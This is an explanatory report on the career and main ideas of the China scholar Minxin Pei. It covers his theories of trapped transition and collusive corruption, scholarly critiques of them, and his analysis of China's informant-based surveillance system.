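# Minxin Pei, scholar of Chinese politics: his career and his main ideas

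## Education, posts, editing and columns

Minxin Pei (born in Shanghai in 1957) is a Chinese-American political scientist who studies how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs China and how it has stayed in power since 1949. He is the Tom and Margot Pritzker '72 Professor of Government at Claremont McKenna College, a liberal arts college in southern California, and he edits *China Leadership Monitor*, an online quarterly about Chinese politics. He has written five books. The first three (1994, 2006 and 2016) are about market reform and why it did not make China democratic. *The Sentinel State* (2024) is about surveillance, and *The Broken China Dream* (2025) is about the return of one-man rule under Xi Jinping. He also writes many newspaper columns, which contain most of his advice to American governments.

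### The state he studies

China is a Leninist party-state, in which one centralised, hierarchical party runs the state and keeps cells throughout the government, the army, the economy and society. It is named after Lenin, whose party in Russia was the model. A Chinese university or state firm has a party committee alongside its ordinary management, and the army answers to the party. Most dictatorships have no party organisation this extensive. In *China: Totalitarianism's Long Shadow*, Pei (2021) argued that economic growth has not loosened the Chinese Communist Party's hold because this system gives the party far more means of resisting liberal pressure than an ordinary authoritarian government has.

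Mao Zedong led the CCP to victory in a civil war in 1949 and ruled until his death in 1976. His Great Leap Forward of 1958 caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and in the Cultural Revolution, from 1966, he set students and workers against the party's own officials. Deng Xiaoping, the dominant leader after him, began economic reforms in 1979. Families could farm for themselves again, and private and foreign companies could do business, but Deng kept the party's monopoly of power. In the 1980s some of his colleagues wanted political reform as well, but that possibility ended in June 1989, when the army fired on crowds in Beijing to end the student-led protests centred on Tiananmen Square. In a column of 31 May 2019, which appears on the German Marshall Fund's *Minxin Pei* page, Pei wrote that at least hundreds of people, if not thousands, were killed, and that China's progress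 towards an open society ended with the massacre.

The economy grew fast in the following two decades, and the party changed its top leader without a purge or a coup. The Wire China's *Minxin Pei on China's Broken Dream* (2025) counts two such successions. Jiang Zemin gave up the last of his three posts (party, state and military) to Hu Jintao in 2004, and Hu made way in 2013 for Xi Jinping, who had become head of the party in late 2012. In March 2018 China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms, and there has been no third succession. In *China: From Tiananmen to Neo-Stalinism*, Pei traced the reversal to Deng, whose strategy, he argued, produced corruption but no enforceable political reform that could have stopped another Mao.

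### From English teacher to political scientist

The fullest record of Pei's career is his CV of 27 November 2023, on the website of Claremont McKenna College (2023). He took a BA in English in 1982 at what is now the Shanghai International Studies University, and taught in its English department from 1981 to 1984. He then moved to the United States for a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing, which he finished at the University of Pittsburgh in 1986. He took an MA in political science at Harvard in 1989 and a PhD there in 1991. In 1992 Harvard gave him its Edward Chase Prize for the best dissertation in a field of political science. He was a graduate student when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests and when communism fell in Eastern Europe. His first article in the *Journal of Democracy*, in January 1992, compared China with the Soviet Union, which had dissolved the month before.

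After a year as a visiting assistant professor at Davidson College in North Carolina, Pei joined Princeton's politics department in 1992. He left in 1998 according to his CV, but in 1997 according to his college profile, Claremont McKenna College's *Minxin Pei*. The later date is more likely because it fits the six years of teaching reported in Carnegie Endowment's *Claremont McKenna College Appoints China Specialist* (2009), and because Pei held the LaPorte Preceptorship, a Princeton award for junior faculty, until 1998.

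Three outside fellowships supported his research in the Princeton years. In 1994–95 the Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford University, made him a national fellow under a scheme that frees younger scholars from teaching so that they can write. That same year he held the World Bank's Robert McNamara Fellowship for research on economic development. The Olin Faculty Fellowship of 1997–98, from a conservative American foundation, funded a year of research by a junior academic. All the refereed journal articles on his CV date from 1996 to 1998 and cover subjects such as citizens' lawsuits against officials, civic associations and bank reform. His later refereed pieces are book chapters, and he has published most of his shorter work in magazines and journals with a policy readership, especially *Foreign Affairs* and the *Journal of Democracy*.

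In January 1999 Pei became a senior associate at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, where he stayed until June 2009. According to his CV, he was co-director of its China Program from January 2002 and sole director from April 2004 to March 2008. His Claremont McKenna College profile lists him as director from 2003, which matches neither appointment. This report uses the CV's dates because they are given by month.

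Claremont McKenna appointed him to the Pritzker chair from July 2009. He also ran the college's Keck Center for International and Strategic Studies until June 2019, and then chaired the Government Department until June 2022. The college gave him its Presidential Award for Merit in 2022 and its Faculty Scholarship Award in 2025. He also held posts at two Washington institutions, as an adjunct at Carnegie until 2011 and as a non-resident fellow of the German Marshall Fund from 2012. The Fund, which promotes cooperation between the United States and Europe, now lists him as a former fellow, although several biographies elsewhere still describe him as a current one.

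### Washington honours and the people who paid

From January to August 2019, Pei was the first holder of the Library of Congress Chair in U.S.-China Relations, a residency at the library's Kluge Center, which brings scholars together with members of Congress. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, funded the position. According to Troutman's *Prof. Minxin Pei named first Library of Congress Chair in U.S.-China Relations*, Pei was to study the CCP's domestic security apparatus, the lessons of the Cold War for keeping competition with China from escalating, and what he called "asymmetrical openness", the friction that arises because Chinese people and companies have freer access to American universities, media and markets than Americans have to Chinese ones.

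On 3 December 2020, Pei gave the Seymour Martin Lipset Lecture on Democracy in the World, named after an American sociologist known for his work on the conditions for democracy. The National Endowment for Democracy and the University of Toronto's Munk School founded the lecture in 2004, and earlier speakers include Anwar Ibrahim, later prime minister of Malaysia, and the China scholar Andrew Nathan (National Endowment for Democracy, *The Seventeenth Annual Seymour Martin Lipset Lecture on Democracy in the World*, 2020). The *Journal of Democracy* prints the lecture each year, and Pei's 2021 article on the party-state came from his lecture.

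Five weeks later the Endowment elected him to its board, according to its announcement, *Kenneth Wollack Elected New Chairman of NED Board of Directors* (2021). The Endowment is a private foundation that receives an annual appropriation from the US Congress and makes almost 2,000 grants a year to groups working for political freedom and human rights abroad. Pei was still a member in October 2026, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Board of Directors* page. The seat shows that he writes about the CCP as someone publicly committed to the spread of democracy, though it has no bearing on whether his evidence is sound.

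In the CV he also lists his major grants, with their amounts.

| Funder | Sum | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States Institute of Peace | $35,000 | 1994–95 | Not stated |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $375,000 | 2001–03 | Political reform in China |
| Henry Luce Foundation | $300,000 | 2002–04 | Legal reform in Shanghai |
| James Kimsey Foundation | $100,000 | 2002–04 | Carnegie's Beijing office |
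| General Motors | $80,000 | 2004–08 | Carnegie's work in China |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $200,000 | 2005–06 | Differences in governance between provinces |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $100,000 | 2006–08 | Medium-term risks in China |
| Luce Foundation | $330,000 | 2007–10 | Energy security and climate change |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $99,895 | 2013–14 | Prospects of regime transition |
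| Carnegie Corporation of New York | $50,000 | 2013–14 | Prospects of regime transition |
| MacArthur Foundation | $100,000 | 2014–16 | Possible pathways to democracy |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $117,180 | 2016–21 | Regime security |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | $84,092 | Not stated | How reform ended in "neo-Stalinism" and a new cold war |

The grants total about $1.97 million, just under half of it from the Smith Richardson Foundation, a private American funder of policy research. Some of the rest supported the running of Carnegie's programme rather than Pei's own studies. The purposes of the grants also show a shift in what he wanted to explain. In the early 2000s he focused on reform, and from 2013 to 2016 three foundations paid $249,895 for work on how the regime might give way to something else. Since then, grants have funded work on how the regime protects itself and why reform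 failed. The purpose of the last grant matches the working subtitle of *The Broken China Dream* in the same CV almost word for word.

### *China Leadership Monitor*

Smith Richardson also funds the journal that Pei edits. The Hoover Institution launched *China Leadership Monitor* in 2002 under the China specialist Alice Miller, a few months before the party congress where Hu Jintao succeeded Jiang Zemin as party leader. The first contributors included the political scientists Joseph Fewsmith and Cheng Li and the economist Barry Naughton. Because the party discloses very little about its internal affairs, they used the old-fashioned method of reading the state-controlled press closely for changes in wording and in who appears where. In its archive of the early issues, Hoover concedes that fewer specialists now work this way, but holds that nothing has replaced the method for following the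 top leadership.

Miller retired in September 2018 and Pei succeeded her. The journal moved from Hoover to its own website on 10 November that year. It still relies on open sources, according to China Leadership Monitor's *About* page, and comes out at the start of March, June, September and December. The first issue on the new site, China Leadership Monitor's *Winter 2018 Issue 58* (2018), contained five articles and an interview. Pei wrote about Xi's standing after a summer of trade war and economic trouble, and judged that discontent in the elite had been widespread but that Xi had kept his authority. Guoguang Wu examined how officials resist Xi, and Ya-Wen Lei found that protests were not declining under Xi.

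A typical issue of China Leadership Monitor now has an editor's note by Pei that summarises the contents, about five long articles and often an interview with the author of a new book. Two articles in the March 2026 issue show what open-source research can do. Joel Wuthnow studied the biographies of purged generals to test the popular theory that factional fighting explained their fall. Timothy Grose used county governments' blogs and officials' diaries to show that long prison sentences had replaced short detention in Xinjiang, the western region where the state had interned Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps.

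As of late November 2026, the most recent issue was number 89, dated 1 September, on whether China has a grand strategy against the United States. In his *Editor's Note*, Pei introduces articles by Ryan Hass on the international order Beijing wants, Zongyuan Zoe Liu on using the financial system to pursue technological self-reliance, Jonathan Czin on the phases of Xi's foreign policy, and Elizabeth Wishnick on military cooperation with Russia. In his own article, *China's Emerging Grand Strategy*, he argues that Chinese leaders began to put security ahead of economic development after the 2018 trade war. He finds an outline of the strategy in the party's October 2020 plan and thinks Mao's doctrine of protracted war, in which the weaker side avoids a decisive battle and outlasts its enemy, probably shaped it. He doubts that Beijing can carry out the strategy well, because Xi makes too many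 decisions himself and ideology has made policy rigid.

### The columns and his advice to Washington

By November 2023 Pei had published more than seven hundred opinion pieces since 1992, or roughly one every two to three weeks. He wrote regular columns for the Italian weekly *L'espresso* (2007–14) and the *Indian Express* (2011–15), and has had one since 2018 in Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. The Society of Publishers in Asia gave him its award for opinion writing in 2016. His CV lists him as a Bloomberg Opinion columnist since 2021, but his Claremont McKenna College profile gives only 2023–24. He may have contributed for two years before he had a regular column. The end date must come from the profile, which is the more recent document.

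Pei also criticises Beijing in these pieces. In August 2020, for example, he called on Xi to release all Uyghur detainees and pay them compensation of up to $14,000 each. His disagreement with Washington is about methods. In November 2018, during the first trade war, Pei (2018), in *It Is Not Too Late to Prevent a Sino-American Cold War*, accepted that the era of constructive engagement was over, but he did not think a cold war had to follow. He attributed the end of engagement partly to the growth of Chinese power since 2000, when China's economy was about 13 per cent the size of America's.

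On 6 August 2019, Pei wrote about what a long contest would demand of the United States, arguing that a democracy cannot sustain a struggle against a powerful rival without lasting political support at home. After the Trump administration ended the Fulbright academic exchange with China and limited the number of Chinese state journalists in the United States, he wrote on 24 August 2020 that the strategy of cutting cultural, educational and journalistic ties was "unwise and counterproductive". This was in a way his answer to the problem of asymmetrical openness that he had taken to the Library of Congress. He accepted that China's restrictions were real but thought it a mistake to copy them. His Bloomberg column of 30 May 2024, "To Beat China, US Should Stop Acting Like China", made the same case about economic policy under President Biden, arguing against putting security before prosperity.

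## Why market reform did not bring democracy

The policy of engagement, whose end Pei accepted in 2018, rested on the hope that trade and growth would eventually make China freer. American presidents of both parties shared that hope, as Ellen Bork noted in *China Syndrome*, her Washington Examiner review of Pei's second book. In that book, published in 2006, Pei argued that growth could make democracy in China less likely. He had been less pessimistic in his first book, published in 1994, which was mildly favourable to China's way of leaving communism.

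### Societal takeover

Alexis de Tocqueville wrote of the French Revolution that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform itself. Pei examined two modern cases of this paradox in *From Reform to Revolution* (1994). Communist leaders in the Soviet Union and China introduced limited reforms that led to far more change than they had planned. The Soviet state collapsed, while in China the party survived but a capitalist economy grew under its rule.

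Pei called the mechanism societal takeover, a term he had already used in the title of a 1992 article, *Societal Takeover in China and the USSR*. He argued that communist rule shuts large groups out of business and public life. When limited reform gives them an opening, they mobilise quickly and push the change further than the leaders wanted, and the regime loses control of it. How this happens depends on a country's social structure and institutions before reform, which is why the Soviet Union and China took different routes.

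To test the idea, Pei compared private business and the mass media in both countries. Society had made its greatest gains in Chinese business, which he covered in a chapter called "China's Capitalist Revolution", and in the Soviet press, where he called the change a "liberal takeover" in his chapter on it. He concluded that a transition from communism would be painful by either route and that democracy alone could not remove the structural obstacles to a market economy. He strongly doubted the merits of the Soviet revolution and implied that he preferred China's gradual change.

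In The American Interest, a reviewer of Pei's third book recalled that critics had accused his earlier work of "unilinear" assumptions about reform, regime change and democracy. According to the reviewer, Pei held in each of his first two books that the regime must either carry out major political reform or decay until it could no longer prevent change. The criticism has some force, because societal takeover explains the spread of private business in China well, but not why the new businesspeople never went on to take over politics.

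### The trapped transition

Pei explained why market reform did not bring democracy in *China's Trapped Transition* (2006), where he rejected three common explanations of China's success. The Carnegie Endowment's *Has China Fallen into a Trapped Transition?* (2006) records the book's launch that March, where he addressed each explanation in turn.

Pei disputed the common belief that economic development would bring political liberalisation. He argued that growth makes local leaders more popular, which reduces the pressure on them to change. Where officials are deeply involved in the economy, growth also makes power more valuable, so they have more reason to keep it. And it pays for what he called "illiberal adaptation", such as winning over new elites and using technology to control the population.

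Economists often preferred China's gradual reform to the "shock therapy" tried in Russia, where the government freed prices and sold state firms within a few years. Pei thought the worldwide record of gradualism was "abysmal". After more than two decades of gradual reform, the state still dominated China's economy. He also thought the economists had misread the purpose of reform, because rulers judge a reform mainly by whether it strengthens or weakens their control.

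The last of the three explanations was that a strong authoritarian state had directed China's economic take-off, as in South Korea or Taiwan. Pei objected that such states are exceptions, because a government strong enough to help business is also strong enough to rob it.

His own theory is the trapped transition, a reform that stalls halfway because going further would cost the ruling party its power. It has four steps:

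1. The party rules partly by patronage. It hands out jobs, loans and licences, so it has to control a large part of the economy.
2. Its leaders therefore open up the smaller and less valuable sectors first and keep hold of the rest.
3. The early reforms succeed. Growth returns, the danger to the regime recedes, and the leaders have less reason to continue.
4. Officials and their business allies now profit from markets that are only half open. They defend those profits, while the reforms that remain, such as selling the big state firms or freeing the courts, would threaten the party itself.

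The evidence for the economic side of Pei's argument was strong in 2006. That February, he wrote in a *Financial Times* article, *China Is Stagnating in Its "Trapped Transition"*, that the state still owned nearly 60 per cent of fixed assets. Bad lending by state banks had cost the country almost 30 per cent of a year's GDP in write-offs and new capital. Even so, the most ambitious bank reform yet kept the state as majority owner, capped foreign ownership at 25 per cent and left the party to appoint the managers.

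Pei's best evidence on the political side is the timing of China's reforms. Bork quotes a passage in which Pei lists the important political reforms, including mandatory retirement for officials, a stronger legislature, legal reform and village self-government. All began in the 1980s, before the economy took off. If prosperity produced political reform, they should have come afterwards. Pei did allow that China might still have been too poor for the usual link between wealth and democracy to apply.

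### Decentralised predation

Pei thought China's partly reformed state had become predatory as well as inefficient. He used the term "decentralised predation" for local officials extracting wealth for themselves because the central government no longer controlled them, and he traced it to four changes in the 1990s. Beijing gave local leaders wide discretion over state property. Its ability to supervise them had declined since 1989. Officials could now move into business or go abroad, so a lifelong career in government mattered less to them. As a result, standards of conduct inside the party changed, and getting rich quickly became normal.

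The ages of corrupt officials give some evidence about their motives. Chinese people spoke of a "fifty-nine phenomenon", in which officials stole most just before they retired. Pei found that corrupt officials were getting younger, as one would expect if they no longer counted on a long career. In the most extreme cases, which he called local mafia states, officials worked with criminal gangs. He listed dozens of documented cases in an appendix. They prove that such places existed, but they cannot show how common they were, because he drew the list from published reports.

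He also described "governance deficits", failures in the ordinary work of government. He counted road deaths, workplace injuries and accidental poisonings, and judged that schools and public health care were deteriorating. According to China Economic Review's *China's development trap*, he opened the book with World Bank rankings. A 1998 ranking placed China's government in the bottom third for quality, near Cameroon, Honduras and Nigeria. Others put China 116th of 199 for regulation and 186th for citizens' voice and government accountability. A low rank in a single year is evidence of weak government, but not of decline. The reviewer's main complaint was that the evidence rarely went past 2002 and so missed a further surge of growth, including rapid change in banking and telecoms, two of the sectors Pei had studied most closely.

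### The growth that followed

The surge continued for years, and by 2022 China's output was $18 trillion, three-quarters of America's (Fang 2023). This growth fits poorly with a book in which Pei wrote that "the predatory state and economic development are, logically, mutually exclusive" and advised other governments to prepare for the possibility of long-term stagnation in China.

Pei later argued that growth hid the stall in reform. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2025), he said that by the end of Hu Jintao's decade in power, growth came almost entirely from booming exports, a favourable age structure and "an epic credit bubble" that would burst ten years later. He could not name one major economic reform by Hu's government, and he noted that productivity growth, a rough measure of the gains from reform, fell steadily in the second half of the period.

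Specialists on the Chinese economy give Pei some support. Fang calls China's rise a growth miracle but not a productivity miracle. In a 2026 interview about his book *Broken China*, Logan Wright said that finance had grown faster than the rest of the economy for almost ten years after the 2008 crash and could no longer produce the same growth.

But Pei also attributes Hu's good fortune to the mass bankruptcy of state firms in the late 1990s and to China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The party carried out both of these large, painful reforms after the changes that, on his account, had already made the state predatory. Reform therefore stalled later than his theory implies. His idea that success weakens the motive for reform fits what happened under Hu, but his claim that predation and development cannot coexist does not.

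The political half of the theory has held up better. China became much richer without becoming democratic. In March 2026, in Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism*, Pei said that democratisation starts when elites choose it. China's leaders avoided that choice by using their new wealth to pay for surveillance, share the spoils with potential opponents, promote nationalism and raise living standards. This explanation expands on his 2006 idea of illiberal adaptation, although he now limits the claim to the "short to medium term".

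### Collusive corruption

In his third book, *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016), Pei explained how officials turn power into money by distinguishing two kinds of property right. A control right is the power to decide what happens to an asset, such as who may build on a piece of land. An ownership right determines whose asset it is and who loses if someone sells it too cheaply. From the 1990s Beijing passed control of land, mines and state firms down to local officials without settling who owned them, so the officials in charge of valuable property had no real owner watching them. Local party chiefs also controlled appointments.

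In these conditions, stealing is easier in a group. Selling land usually requires approval from several offices, any of which can block the sale, and an asset without a clear owner attracts several claimants. Pei calls this collusive corruption, in which officials, businesspeople or criminals act together. It may involve a superior and subordinates, colleagues within an agency, or officials and outsiders.

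An official also needs a partner in business. Few officials know how to get the most profit from a building site or a mine, and one who resigns to go into business loses the protection of office and may anger the party. Pei searched a Chinese database for mayors and local party secretaries who had left for business between 1994 and 2015 and found ten. Most officials who wanted to get rich stayed in office and worked through relatives or friends.

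To study how this worked, he collected 260 cases from published sources, almost all from the 1990s onwards, and sorted them into six groups.

| Who colluded | Cases | Some findings |
|---|---|---|
| Officials buying and selling posts | 50 | Median of 27 posts sold; 86% of the sellers also colluded with businesspeople |
| Officials and businesspeople | 50 | Median takings 9.5 million yuan; median duration eight years |
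| Managers of state firms | 50 | Median takings 6.4 million yuan; median duration seven years |
| Police and organised crime | 50 | In at least a fifth, crime bosses obtained cheap land or mines |
| Judges and court officials | 30 | Several officials in each case |
| Regulators | 30 | Several officials in each case |

The takings are those of the chief offender, and 9.5 million yuan was about $1.4 million in 2016. In the fifty cases of collusion between officials and businesspeople, seven chief offenders held provincial rank, 25 prefectural, 14 county and four lower. A typical case involved eleven officials. Land and real estate figured in 34 of the cases, construction in 28, mining in 13 and the restructuring of state firms in ten. Thirty-four of the chief offenders also faced charges of buying or selling official posts, which Pei saw as a way of recruiting accomplices.

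Forty-two of the fifty were promoted while committing their crimes, and Pei concluded that the risk of detection was low. He may be right, but the sample cannot establish this because it includes only officials who were eventually caught, and no one knows how many were not.

The career of Ji Jianye, as the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang (2021) tells it in *The Robber Barons of Beijing*, shows how an official could profit from public money he controlled but did not own. Ji became party secretary of Yangzhou, a city in eastern China, in 2004. He demolished and rebuilt so much of it that people called him "Bulldozer Ji". Nearly all the government contracts went to Gold Mantis, a private construction company owned by his old friends, and its profits grew fifteenfold in six years. The friends paid Ji kickbacks and gave him shares when the company listed on the stock market. In 2010 he was promoted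 to mayor of Nanjing, a provincial capital. Investigators discovered the arrangement only later.

### The *Asia Policy* roundtable

Three scholars reviewed the book in Sun, Bachman and colleagues' *Minxin Pei's China's Crony Capitalism*, a roundtable published in the journal *Asia Policy* in January 2017 that included a reply from Pei. All three praised his documentation but disagreed with him about what it could prove.

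In *A Partial View of China's Governance Trajectory* (2017), Nicholas Howson criticised Pei's data. Pei took his 260 cases from state media, and most are party disciplinary cases, few of which reached a criminal court. The party publishes such stories for its own purposes, including to attack political enemies, and Howson knew some of the allegations to be untrue. The party also rarely exposes wrongdoing at the centre, so the sample consists mainly of local officials. Pei warned that his cases were not representative but still drew firm conclusions from them. For example, his sample has five cases of the sale of posts in poor Henan and five in rich Guangdong, and he inferred that the practice existed in regions at every level of development.

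Pei conceded most of the facts. He answered that corruption is hidden, so anyone who studies it has to use either opinion surveys or what the authorities release. Howson wanted him to control for false allegations, but nobody can tell which ones are false. Pei asked readers to treat his numbers as best estimates until better data exist, and he put more weight on what the cases show about method, such as how officials pay for a post and how a network breaks up. That is a reasonable defence of the descriptions. A few genuine cases from Henan and Guangdong are enough to show that a practice exists in both provinces, but not how common it is in either. Claims about change over time are weaker still because, as the reviewer in The American Interest pointed out, fifty cases of each kind are too few when spread over almost three decades and many provinces.

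Howson also rejected the idea that ownership was unclear. He argued that everyone knew the party-state was the owner, and that the struggle was over who could use its property. Pei replied that a regime is not a person, so whoever currently controls its assets can behave as their owner. The two are close to describing the same situation in different words.

Yan Sun thought property was too narrow an explanation for corruption. The sale of posts, police protection for gangs and bribery in the courts don't require state assets, and neither does corruption in hospitals or school admissions. All of these involve unchecked power. Crony capitalism has also flourished in Asian countries where public ownership had nothing to do with it. Pei answered that he had set out to explain the looting of state assets, not every kind of corruption. He added that in the groups of cases without a direct link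 to property, the chief offender's median takings were between 510,000 and 760,000 yuan, compared with 9.5 million in the business cases.

Pei noted in the book that the officials who colluded with businesspeople were more senior than those who sold posts, and that their rank probably also explained part of the striking gap in income. In his reply, he also accepted that collusion spread to police and courts for reasons unrelated to property, including the trade in posts. So his theory explains why some corruption became so lucrative, but Sun's explanation, unchecked power, better accounts for how corruption reached every part of the state.

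David Bachman again raised the problem of growth. He wrote that a predatory state is one like Zaire under its dictator Mobutu Sese Seko, where the ruler's circle took nearly all the wealth and the economy did not grow. Chinese officials could be corrupt and still do what Beijing wanted. His example was Mu Suixin, mayor of the northern industrial city of Shenyang, who fell in 2001 over a bribery ring run by a local criminal group. An American documentary crew had been filming Mu until his arrest, and the film showed him as a decisive man working hard to find jobs for the unemployed. Bachman also cited research showing that the local leaders who produced the most growth were promoted fastest. Pei replied that this research covers only mayors and party chiefs, whereas most buyers of posts rank lower. He added that many candidates have similar records, so a bribe can decide who is promoted. Growth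 and bribery can both affect promotion, but Pei's reply does not explain how the economy grew so much while officials looted so much.

### Ang's rival account

Ang's *China's Gilded Age* (2020) is an attempt to answer exactly that question. According to Crandall and Crandall (2021), in their review of *China's Gilded Age*, she quotes Pei's forecasts from 2006 and 2016 as examples of the alarm that China's corruption had caused among close observers. Her explanation is that corruption comes in four types with different economic effects:

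- Petty theft, such as police officers shaking people down in the street.
- Grand theft, in which leaders move public money into private accounts.
- Speed money, small bribes that get an official to do an ordinary job faster.
- Access money, large rewards to powerful officials for valuable privileges such as cheap land, credit or contracts.

Ang compares theft to a toxic drug because it drains an economy and brings no benefit in return. She compares speed money to a painkiller and access money to steroids, since access money produces fast growth with serious side effects. It speeds growth because officials profit from the investment they attract, which gives them a reason to attract more.

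She argues that China moved from theft to access money. Around 2000 the premier, Zhu Rongji, merged public bank accounts to eliminate slush funds, made government agencies give up their side businesses and replaced cash payments with electronic ones. Embezzlement cases then fell steadily, while bribery cases multiplied and involved larger sums and more senior people. In a 2011 survey, 9 per cent of Chinese respondents said they had paid a bribe for a public service in the past year, compared with 54 per cent in India and 84 per cent in Cambodia.

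Those findings are hard to reconcile with decentralised predation. If Beijing had lost control of its local officials, it should not have been able to suppress the kinds of theft that hurt ordinary people most. Case numbers depend partly on what prosecutors choose to pursue, but the survey results do not.

Ang also explains the importance of land differently. In 1994 Beijing took back most tax revenue and left local governments short of money, but it allowed them to lease out land. In the two decades after 1999, their income from leases grew more than 120-fold. They also borrowed through companies set up to get round a ban on budget deficits, and built roads, subways and housing. Her interpretation of Ji Jianye's career therefore differs from what Pei's theory would suggest. Ji took bribes, but he also rebuilt Yangzhou, and tourism flourished there. In her view, calling such a state predatory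 misses how it works.

Ang's account fits the years of rapid growth better than Pei's. It works best for land and construction, where an official has to get something built before he can take his share. It is less convincing for the managers in Pei's sample who looted their own state firms, since they could profit without building anything. Her view of the harm is close to Pei's. She writes that access money pushed too much investment into real estate, gave well-connected firms an unfair advantage and widened inequality. Local government debt rose from about $1.7 trillion at the first national audit in 2011 to $4 trillion in 2020, nearly as much as local governments' total income that year.

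## Informants, police and technology in China's surveillance state

The local governments that ran up this debt also pay for about 85 per cent of China's domestic security, by Pei's figures. Total spending on domestic security rose 24-fold between 1991 and 2020, according to WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024). In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei examined what the party got for the money. He found that the system relies mainly on people, rather than on the cameras, facial recognition and phone tracking that press reports had concentrated on. He argued that other dictatorships can buy the equipment but cannot copy the organisation behind it.

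### Preventive repression

Pei calls it reactive repression when a dictatorship arrests, imprisons or shoots people after they protest. Preventive repression uses intelligence, surveillance and intimidation to stop them from organising. In Kuo's interview for The Diplomat, *'The Sentinel State'* (2024), Pei argued that prevention costs less and is safer for the regime, because a government already in crisis cannot be sure that its soldiers will obey orders.

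In his view the party learned this in 1989, when the killings around Tiananmen Square damaged its reputation and split its leadership. Under Mao the state had already watched about 20 million people, mostly former landlords, rich peasants and capitalists, and controlled them by crude means such as forbidding them to move. But Mao's campaigns kept disrupting this surveillance. The slump after the Great Leap Forward forced the party to lay off police officers, and during the Cultural Revolution it dismantled its spy network, as Pei told Behuniak in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"* (2024). China had fewer than 800,000 police officers in 1989 and more than 2 million twenty years later.

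### Distributed surveillance

East Germany left surveillance to one secret police agency, the Stasi. Such an agency is expensive, and because it holds all the files and runs all the agents, it can turn on the ruling party. Pei points out that dictators are overthrown by their own colleagues more often than by popular uprisings. He calls China's system distributed surveillance. It avoids the danger by spreading the work and its cost over several police agencies, workplaces, universities and neighbourhood bodies.

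Political-legal committees, which are CCP bodies at each level of the state, coordinate the surveillance system and oversee the police, the courts and domestic security. Pei says no communist regime in the Soviet bloc had anything like them. The central political-legal committee sets the year's priorities at a conference every winter, and local committees pass them down. Before sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the legislature in March, local authorities may assign a team of five to watch one person.

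The party also tries to keep its security chiefs from becoming too strong. The head of the central committee and the ministers of state security and public security serve only one term, while one Stasi chief served for more than two decades. Xi excluded the committee's head from the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. He also purged the committees and extended them from the counties down to the townships, as Perry recounts in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping* (2024).

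Three police agencies divide the targets of surveillance. The Ministry of State Security watches people with foreign connections. A domestic secret police inside the Ministry of Public Security watches dissidents and members of underground churches who have no foreign connections. Ordinary police stations watch lower-priority targets. Universities, state firms and neighbourhood committees also watch their own students, employees and residents, and many of them pay for their own security staff.

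Grid management is the newest layer. Officials divide a community into grids of about 1,000 people, each with an attendant who reports on everything from broken street lights to residents' movements. Beijing's Dongcheng district began the experiment in 2004, and by the end of the 2010s the country had more than a million grids on paper. One township in Ningxia, in the north-west, told its attendants to visit ten households a week and important petitioners (people who take complaints against officials to higher authorities) every day.

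Pei found in his 2021 article *Grid Management* that much of this was relabelling. Hiring a full-time attendant for every grid would add 1.4 million employees and cost about 50 billion yuan a year, and Beijing provided no dedicated money. Most local governments therefore gave new titles to people who already worked for neighbourhood committees. In Dazhou, Sichuan, only 3 per cent of attendants were paid full-timers. About 90 per cent of what attendants reported in the countryside was trivial or useless, partly because they had quotas to fill. Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*, also concluded that the grids extend existing structures of local government.

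### The informants

Three kinds of informant work within this system. The most numerous are the *xinxiyuan* (information personnel), whom local party organisations seem to recruit. The police run the other two groups, which are more secretive: the *teqing* (special intelligence personnel) and the *ermu* ("ears and eyes"), who work for officers on the beat. These officers like to recruit people who see a lot of comings and goings, such as taxi drivers, security guards and street cleaners.

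Some informants volunteer because the party can reward them. A student may get party membership or a guaranteed place in graduate school. Others cannot easily refuse. Pei told WBUR that a taxi driver has to renew his licence every year and may lose it if he says no.

Pei knows little about the police informants, and most of it comes from Shaanxi, a province in central China whose police published figures for 15 years, probably by accident. They had about four informants for every 10,000 residents. At that rate, the police would have about half a million nationwide. Roughly a tenth infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watched places such as stations and shopping malls, and the rest passed on whatever they heard.

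The general informants produce few reports for their number. Local reports show that each provides 0.4 pieces of information on average, from which Pei infers that about 60 per cent report nothing. That is a minimum, since some informants must file more than one report. Only about 3 per cent of the informants' reports are "enemy intelligence" about dissidents, banned religious groups or suspected terrorists. Another 20 to 30 per cent describe how people react to government policy and political events, and about 70 per cent cover social matters such as unemployment and house prices. If these ratios hold nationally and the figures are annual, the network produces between 120,000 and 185,000 reports on political enemies a year.

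Pei thinks even the idle informants are useful to the state, because people who suspect that a colleague or neighbour may be reporting on them trust each other less and so find it harder to organise. This is plausible, but he has no measure of it. In *Pei's Sentinel State*, a review in *Surveillance & Society*, Alrawi (2024) wanted the book to draw on research into this kind of "chilling effect".

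### The watch lists and the arithmetic

China keeps two lists of people to watch. The police run the Key Populations list, mostly former prisoners, who stay on it for five years after release, along with drug users and members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The police class only about 3 per cent of the people on this list as political threats. Local authorities keep the more political Key Individuals list, which includes persistent petitioners, religious believers outside the official churches, ethnic minorities and former soldiers, who are well organised and sometimes protest. Key Individuals' details go into a national database that alerts police in another city when one of them arrives.

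| Group | People | Share of 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| General informants | 9.8–15.4 million | 0.7–1.1% |
| People on the two watch lists | 7.3–12.7 million | 0.5–0.9% |
| Uniformed police | About 2 million | 0.14% |
| Domestic secret police | 60,000–100,000 | Under 0.01% |
| Secret police at East Germany's ratio | 8.4 million | 0.6% |

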